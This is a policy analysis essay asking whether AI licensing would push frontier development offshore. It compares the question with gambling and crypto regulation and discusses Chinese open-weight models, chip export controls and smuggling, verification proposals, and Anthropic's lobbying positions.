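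- **People who gave up:** A survey of Chinese programmers could ask who stopped using Claude, who never tried it and what they use instead. Records from resellers include only the people who got through.
- **Identity checks:** Anthropic already checks only some users. If it chose a share of suspicious accounts at random, it could compare how many checked and unchecked customers were still active a month later, including under replacement accounts.

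## Could an unlicensed developer serve the world from offshore?

A US developer would find it hard to escape a licence by moving offshore, because the US and its allies control most of the chips that frontier training needs. But customers could get an unlicensed model even if no US developer moved. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published the weights of a model about three months behind the best American one, and no government can recall them. US chip controls may slow the next such model, though smuggling and rented computing have weakened those controls.

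### Moving a developer abroad

A betting site can operate offshore with software, a web address, a way to take payments and a licence from a tolerant government. The bookmaker Victor Chandler could move to Gibraltar and keep his British customers with a free telephone line. A frontier AI developer would find this harder because it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, billions of dollars, and researchers whom its rivals also want to hire.

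Chips are the hardest part to get elsewhere. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. The US claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to more foreign-made chips and chipmaking tools.

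The table's rough figures for other inputs come from the research group Epoch AI (computing), Stanford University's AI Index (investment), the think tank MacroPolo (researchers) and the International Energy Agency (electricity). The industry has grown very fast since these were compiled, so only the broad proportions are useful.

| Input | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in known large AI clusters, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
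| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Leading AI researchers, by place of work, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | about 45% | about 25% |

American allies account for much of the remainder. The investment figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China. Electricity is the input the US controls least, because China generates about a third of the world's supply and the Gulf states have plenty of cheap gas.

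A developer that wanted to avoid both American and Chinese rules would have few places to go. The Gulf states have money and electricity but depend on American chips, which need a US licence. A rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption in those five countries, but a developer that moved its head office from San Francisco to Singapore would lose the exemption just when it needed to build new data centres. Moving to Britain or Japan would be easier, but both are more likely to help American regulators.

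In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicted that AI would nevertheless follow offshore finance, with an "archipelago" of services in countries with weak rules. In one example, a company that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election sets up a holding company in Bermuda, which licenses a model from an Irish firm, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. This is a plausible way to misuse an existing model, but somebody still has to build the model first.

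Nussbaum also pointed out that ships are large and easy to track, yet their owners register them in Panama or Liberia to escape stricter rules. Owners can do this because international law puts ships mainly under the authority of the country whose flag they fly, but a data centre has to follow the law of the place where it stands. Nussbaum accepted that the most capable systems of 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose, and expected smaller, cheaper models to spread to less careful firms. Open-weight models have since made that part of the argument much stronger.

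Spyware companies set up abroad to avoid export controls. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and related technology. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how sellers created subsidiaries where rules were lighter. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it.

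Spyware companies, like bookmakers, need skilled programmers but little equipment, unlike frontier developers such as Anthropic. Their history is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers would move, but better evidence about whether those developers' customers would. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export law allowed this, even though the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military.

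A finished model is also much easier to move than the equipment that trained it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would have more than enough memory to hold the model and could serve a modest number of users. An offshore service could therefore start with stolen weights instead of training its own model.

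In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. The government announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. Officials can still write to a particular company, as they did to Anthropic in June, but a letter does little to prevent theft.

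### Switching to a Chinese model

Customers can already choose a developer that has never held a US licence. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

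The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the figure depends on the date of measurement. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

Private tests, whose questions developers can't see or practise on, suggest a larger gap. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% relied on private questions or answers. The leading open-weight model then trailed by 12 points instead of 3, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58. The new index also covers different tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole change. But *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on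 private ones.

These studies compare open-weight with closed models, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese with American ones, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A closed Chinese model could be closer to the frontier than the open-weight ones. The gap could also be larger than measured because, as Raschka notes, American developers may have reached each score earlier with unreleased models.

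A customer who switches to Kimi gives up some capability and saves money. Kimi costs $2.11 per task on the older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $5.90, about 2.8 times as much, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. But Kimi produced 150 million tokens during testing, compared with a median of 87 million, at a slightly slower speed than average. At those rates, a job would take about 1.8 times as long as with a typical model. As with DeepSeek, customers who don't want to send their data to China can use another host.

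The lost capability matters less for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, while closed developers may keep an advantage where they can train directly on user feedback. A company sorting invoices has little reason to pay nearly three times as much, but one looking for flaws in its own software before attackers find them may need the best model available.

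The gap also limits how long licensing can take. A 30-day review before release would use up about a third of a 93-day lead. If American developers had to wait 16 months, as Kalshi did for its election contracts, Moonshot could offer better models than theirs for most of that time. This assumes Moonshot can keep up its pace without copying American models. Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's answers, and if it does, delaying American releases would also give it less to copy.

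### Published weights

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. Users can also train the published model on the missing material.

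Attackers already use open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. A ban on publishing weights would not have cut off the resold access. The agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, so a rule on models is only one way to reduce the harm and may not be the cheapest.

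Some abilities will be harder for defenders to cope with. An attacker can study a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw on computers without the update. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

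After a developer publishes a model, officials can still pressure the companies that host it and the businesses that use it. This could work better than it did with Tornado Cash, because few individuals own sixteen advanced chips. But it would mostly stop law-abiding customers, as the Tornado Cash sanctions did, while a criminal group could rent the hardware abroad or use a smaller model.

A US licence for open-weight models would also apply to American developers first. Amazon published Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, about six months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. If a regulator had forbidden its release, anyone who wanted an open-weight model could have used Kimi, which was already better. The case for stopping Ergo would have to be that it gives attackers something Kimi does not.

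Regulators can offer foreign developers benefits as well as threats. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests free safety tests and certificates for developers of open-weight models. A developer might accept because a certificate would reassure cautious business customers. But the certificate would cover only the weights that were tested, and users can change them afterwards. Chinese developers may also restrain themselves. EconoTimes reports on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers before release, partly by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model already available.

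### Chip controls and smuggling

Moonshot and its Chinese rivals need chips to train their next models, which gives the US some influence over developers it can't license. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate outside the US.

The US has since loosened some of its chip controls and tightened others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell China some less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as US customers do, and buyers must have identity checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. The November rule tightened the controls by addressing rented computing. A Chinese company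 that couldn't buy chips for Shanghai had often been able to rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, about 21 times the threshold, to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts from many separate data centres. That would be more useful for experiments or for answering customers' questions than for a large training run, because the rule adds together data centres that work as one.

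The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The bureau officials who must enforce the rule may therefore have had little say in what it requires.

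Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, which would be enough for several training runs the size of Meta's.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known suspected case of AI chip smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts the case, drawing on New York Times reporting. Three weeks after the US extended its controls to Chinese companies abroad in 2023, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then promised it business, lenders provided billions of dollars, and suppliers shipped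 it chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, may have been one of them. US controls don't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the US, so suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence.

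Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

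In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. That leaves open whether Nvidia ignored warning signs, and Huang did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, including those that customers later resell, so it has less reason than the government to look closely.

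A gap of three months does not prove whether the controls work, because without them the gap might have closed or stayed the same. The November rule could provide better evidence. EconoTimes reported a forecast that limits on computing could delay the Chinese developer Z.AI's next model into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. If that happens while American developers keep their pace, rented chips were probably important to Chinese progress.

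Control over chips would also become less useful if developers could improve models without increasingly large training runs. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built around training scale will miss progress from other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Reasoning also needs chips, but a developer can spread that work across more places, making it harder for officials to spot.

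### Identity checks, location checks and certification

Three proposals would make these routes harder to use. None of them does much about weights that people have already downloaded.

| Proposal | Developer that moves abroad | Existing Chinese developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Make it harder to rent under another name | Limit the computing it can rent outside China | Can keep banned users off large hosts |
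| Chip location checks | Reveal chips that leave an approved country | Reveal smuggled chips that still respond | No effect on chips in approved places |
| Jurisdictional certification | Gives the new home country a reason to regulate it | Works only if China wants certification | No effect on existing copies |

**Identity checks** would require cloud providers to find out who is renting their chips. The Commerce Department proposed this in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A provider that refuses a large customer loses money, as Binance would have if it had excluded its American VIPs. Amazon and Microsoft have too much other business to risk it for one customer, but a new company like Megaspeed, whose first large customer was Alibaba, might have no business left after an honest check.

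The weakest step is identifying who is behind the customer. A passport check doesn't reveal who really owns a Singapore company with a Singaporean director. The Atlantic Council therefore wants disclosure of the real owners throughout the chain of AI resellers and business customers, and checks on people who leave restricted companies and reappear at new ones. The checks would also need to apply in many countries, since a provider without them could take the customers that others refuse. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists regulatory arbitrage as one reason for international rules. It finds a strong case for overseeing computing providers internationally and a weaker one for chip distribution.

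**Location checks** time a chip's reply to work out the farthest it could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a coded reply that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × *t* / 2 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than about 500 km away and can't be in China, which is over 1,900 km from Singapore at its nearest point. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause one.

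Nvidia has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, though Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Chipmakers have reason to be careful with such tools because they could lose sales. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in its chips, and foreign customers who fear American surveillance may prefer Chinese chips. Smugglers can also keep chips offline, so that the seller knows they have stopped reporting but not where they are. The biggest weakness is that a chip's location does not identify its user. A chip in Malaysia would pass the location check even if a Chinese company were renting it from Shanghai.

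**Jurisdictional certification** would put pressure on governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets a common standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that uncertified countries made with AI, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country that wanted to host offshore AI developers, as Gibraltar hosts online gambling companies, would then put its other exports at risk.

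The proposal borrows partly from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are more cautious about customers from listed countries, which gives governments a reason to reform. The United Arab Emirates was added to the list in 2022, tightened its rules and was removed in 2024. But its economy depends heavily on foreign banks. China has much less reason to fear exclusion, because few countries could afford to ban Chinese goods made with the help of Chinese AI.

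The import ban is probably the weakest step, even for small countries, because a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a product. A country might also certify itself but enforce little, as Alderney did with Full Tilt. And the US would have to apply the same standard at home or risk losing a trade case, as it did to Antigua.

Caputo and colleagues suggest a more modest version, in which Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. Countries could start in pairs, without a new organisation or an import ban. The CFTC already does something similar when it lets a foreign exchange serve Americans while supervised by the exchange's home regulator. Such an arrangement would work best between countries that already trust each other's regulators, so it would do more to spare American developers duplicate tests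 in Britain than to bring Moonshot under a licence.

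## Where does the comparison with gambling and finance fail?

The comparison fails most clearly on how much leakage a government can tolerate. A gambling regulator can do a lot of good even if a tenth of players use offshore sites, but a licence meant to prevent a catastrophic attack may fail if even one person who would misuse the model gets it. Other differences help the AI regulator. For example, a frontier developer is much harder to hide than a bookmaker.

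The argument from precedent, which predicts that AI licensing will go the way of gambling and crypto licensing, runs as follows:

- Unlicensed rivals can supply a close substitute for the licensed service.
- Customers can reach those rivals.
- Stricter licences therefore move activity offshore more than they reduce it.
- AI is like gambling and finance in these respects.

Customers who can reach a close substitute still need a reason to switch, and a licence may add too little cost to give them one.

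### Is there a close substitute?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, competed directly with the best American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. Running the index's tests cost 57% less with Kimi than with Claude Fable 5, though Kimi was less than half as fast.

But businesses buy more than a model. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, points to product bundles, the cost of switching, contracts that customers trust and enough computing power to serve everyone. Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. Investors seem to have seen Kimi mainly as a threat to other Chinese developers. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35% and 17% around its release, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 2% and 5%. Other news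 also moved prices that week, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Some customers have switched anyway. According to Taboga, closed models handled about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025 on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models. In July 2026, the closed models of four American developers handled 23%. The later figure leaves out other companies' closed models, so the comparison probably overstates the fall. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that many of them use several models at once, and that the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts.

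Nearly all of this switching happened before the US government restricted any model, so licensing can't have caused it. Open models are a close substitute for much routine work, and customers switch when it suits them. They are a weaker substitute for harder work, because they trail by eight to ten months on private tests.

### Can customers reach it?

In July 2026, American businesses could lawfully use Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi, but officials were reportedly considering a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban in a company statement, partly because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. A ban would probably keep most large companies from using Kimi but have little effect on anyone else.

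Some argue that AI is easier to license than betting because developers need access to large markets. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act covers a provider abroad if it intends people in the EU to use its system's output. A company that wants European customers therefore can't escape the Act by moving. But if an employee abroad turns the system's output into a decision and sends only the decision to Europe, the company can argue that a human produced it, so the Act doesn't apply.

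AI also differs from gambling in its dependence on specialised hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power keep records of their customers and help enforce the rules on developers. Banks did something similar for gambling, but bookmakers could replace bank transfers with cryptocurrency. AI developers have no comparable replacement for advanced chips. The paper accepts that cloud companies and developers might move to countries with lighter rules unless governments coordinate. Better hardware and software could also reduce the need for large data centres.

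Both replies are convincing when applied to a large company that wants to sell openly or train a new frontier model, but weak when applied to someone who has already downloaded one.

### Would a stricter licence move activity or reduce it?

The gambling record only partly supports the claim that strict rules mostly move activity offshore. Dutch gamblers probably lost less money after the rules tightened, even counting losses on offshore sites. American spending on online gambling fell by more than half between 2005 and 2012.

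OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that China has had binding rules since 2023. Baidu waited about six months for regulators to complete the security assessment of its chatbot, Ernie Bot. A developer that left the US to avoid a safety test would face another in China, the only other country with a comparable AI industry.

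AI customers may also care less about price than bettors do. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relationship held for a single model, a licence that raised its price by 20% would reduce its use by little more than 1%. The actual drop would probably be larger, because the study compared different models and the expensive ones are often better.

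A licence that delays or weakens an AI model is more likely to drive customers away than one that adds a modest fee. Cost matters more in online betting, because sites offer similar odds on a football match and a few percentage points of tax can decide where a heavy bettor goes.

### Harm to users and harm to others

Gambling rules mainly protect the gambler. The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Learning From the Addiction Industry* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found nearly three Kalshi accounts lost money for every one that profited. A rule that protects most of these customers achieves most of its purpose, even if some leave for a site without it.

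Rules for frontier models also try to protect people who never use the models. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Some financial rules have a similar purpose, including the sanctions on Tornado Cash, which targeted criminals. Those sanctions are a closer precedent for dangerous uses of AI than a betting limit is, but a less encouraging one, because the criminals kept using the service while many ordinary users left.

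Suppose ten people want to use a model for an attack, and each independently has a 30% chance of getting access. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one gets access is about 97%. If each has only a 1% chance, that falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

The same calculation gives the leakage that a government can tolerate. With *n* malicious users and an acceptable chance *q* that any of them gets in, each user's chance must be no higher than

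1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*)

To keep the chance that at least one malicious user gets through to 10%, each user's chance must be about 1% if there are ten of them and 0.1% if there are a hundred. The Dutch market, where 5% to 9% of players use offshore sites, looks well controlled by gambling standards. But if ten malicious users each had a 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Determined attackers would probably get through more often than the average gambler.

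But an attacker who gets access to a model may still fail, because they lack the skill, materials or patience, or because the police intervene. The last column of the table uses an assumed 5% chance of success for each person who gets access.

| Each person's chance of access | Chance that at least one of ten gets access | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 14% |
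| 15% | 80% | 7% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% |

If attacks usually fail, cutting the share of would-be attackers who get access from 30% to 15% roughly halves the chance of a successful attack, even though it barely changes the chance that at least one of them gets access. A leaky restriction is therefore still useful in that case, but much less so if access almost guarantees success. Nobody knows the success rate, which surely differs between hacking and biological weapons.

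The calculation also assumes that people's chances are independent. If all ten depend on the same reseller, the chance that at least one gets in falls from 97% to 30%, but if one gets in, all ten do. Publishing a model's weights similarly gives access to everyone with suitable hardware at once.

A licence can also help by delaying attackers. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index, so a licence that kept attackers off the closed models would give defenders about that long to prepare for each new ability. That is useful time for repairing software, although some users will install the repairs late. But it is far too short to prepare for biological attacks, since Amodei thinks that defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. In its framework, Anthropic therefore asks governments to start building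 disease surveillance and stockpiles before they need them.

### Liquidity and capability

Traders want liquidity, meaning enough other traders to buy and sell quickly at a good price. Someone with $50,000 of contracts to sell gets a better price on a busy exchange than on an otherwise identical quiet one, so splitting customers by country makes an exchange less attractive to them. According to the think tank AIBM (2026), Bloomberg reported in April that Polymarket was working with the CFTC to bring its main exchange to the US instead of building out a separate American app. Access to the larger pool of traders would be a good reason for this.

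An AI model's answers are no worse when few other people use it. Extra customers can make the service worse in the short run, as Moonshot found when it ran out of capacity. Over time, a popular developer can use its customers' data to improve its models, but a new customer doesn't have to wait for others to join before the model is useful.

An unlicensed AI service can therefore win customers faster than an unlicensed exchange, because it only needs a better or cheaper model, but it can lose them just as fast. Many American traders stayed on Polymarket's offshore exchange after Kalshi offered them a licensed alternative, partly because other traders were already there. AI customers have less reason to stay with an offshore model once a better licensed one appears. A government that made its AI licence too strict might win back lost business more easily than a gambling regulator would, provided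 the country's developers had not fallen behind in the meantime.

### What leaves a trace

An offshore bookmaker has to collect deposits and pay winners, usually through a bank or a public blockchain. Banks could refuse payments to poker sites, and Harry Crane could estimate American trading on Polymarket because the exchange's trades were public. The payment and trading records were incomplete, but investigators could start from them.

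Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't need to stay in contact with its developer. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace. A regulator could count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a whole company. An AI channelisation rate would therefore be even less reliable than the Dutch figures for gambling.

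Hosted models leave records that are in some ways better than a bank's, because the provider can see what a customer asked for, while a bank sees only a payment. But the provider has to recognise misuse among a huge number of ordinary requests. According to the trade site PPC Land, Anthropic admits that it can often identify the accounts copying its models only after they have copied a great deal.

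Training a frontier model is much harder to conceal than using one, so officials are more likely to find an unlicensed developer than an unlicensed user. China's hidden bitcoin miners are a reason not to be too confident of this.

### What governments want

Governments often earn money from licensed gambling and lose tax when players go offshore. They also tax AI companies, but they care far more about AI's effect on military power and economic growth. President Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to the Center for American Progress. A government with that aim may drop its licensing rules as soon as they seem to help a foreign rival.

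The restrictions on Fable and Mythos lasted less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile and argues that this undercuts global safety. Fear of China may explain the reversal, but so may the new safeguards Anthropic had added by then. Either way, a developer deciding whether to invest in compliance or move abroad can't assume that the current rules will last.

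A government's wish to lead in AI can also make enforcement much stricter. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, a country of 1.4 billion people, a step no government has taken to stop an online casino. But the contrast with gambling is only partial. Gibraltar competed for bookmakers, and the CFTC had sued nine states by June 2026 to stop them from regulating prediction markets, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*.

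### Would licensing entrench the largest developers?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the technologist Jeremy Howard made an early and detailed case against licensing. He notes that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always do harm as well as good. A regulator could therefore make it safe, he argues, only by limiting the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT while the developer's staff kept the full model. If AI became very powerful, those insiders would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government. Rivals would then try to steal the weights or train their own models. New companies would need the regulator's permission to match the leaders, and the leaders would try to capture the regulator.

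Howard would instead regulate how AI is used. Companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks first.

Howard was right that models would spread, as Kimi and DeepSeek show. His prediction that people could evade limits on computing by linking home computers has held up less well, since frontier developers still depend on huge data centres. He also argued that developing a model can't cause harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their models when they test them, and a dangerous one could do damage then, so a rule that applied only to customers wouldn't prevent that.

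Newer statements put more weight on competition. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that universities can barely get access to the best systems, even though these build on university research. Nvidia argues in its letter that early restrictions on open models would drive innovation overseas, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The point about defenders is fair, but it supports giving them early access at least as much as it supports giving everyone the weights.

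Supporters of licensing have long accepted part of this criticism. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that regulators would depend on the industry for expertise and might adopt its views. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

A licence does not have to cover small developers. Anthropic's framework would apply only to a company that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would exempt most startups and universities, but it would cover a well-funded newcomer that spent $2 billion before it had any customers, which is the sort of company most likely to challenge the leaders.

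### What Kalshi's and Anthropic's conduct shows

Licensed companies want to keep their rivals out, but they don't all want strict rules. Kalshi has lobbied for lighter rules on licensed exchanges and for action against offshore ones. It has also tested the limits of its own licence. In November 2026 the CFTC warned Kalshi that it faced charges, reportedly for offering dozens of products without notifying the agency. Kalshi called this a "procedural error" involving a handful of contracts (Wilkins, 2026, *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi*).

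Anthropic has asked for stricter rules on itself. Amodei wrote in June that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI's proposal was weaker because its evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). The largest developers don't agree on which rules would benefit them.

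Anthropic could still gain from strict rules. A Fudan University commentary suggests that Amodei's emphasis on risk helps build market confidence ahead of a possible share offering. The chip controls that Anthropic supports would also hold back Moonshot and DeepSeek. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, even though it would have protected Anthropic's sales more directly.

The open-weight side has commercial interests too. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed the open-weight letter a day after its release, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) note that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power.

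Anthropic's private proposals were less strict than its public ones. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

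Anthropic had reason to want a court involved after the Commerce Department shut down two of its models with a letter. Its June framework had already listed court enforcement as an option, so that part of its draft was consistent with the framework. The framework also opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal system and suggested licensing evaluators. Other parts of the draft are harder to reconcile with those positions, because they would have overridden some state laws on AI safety and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws.
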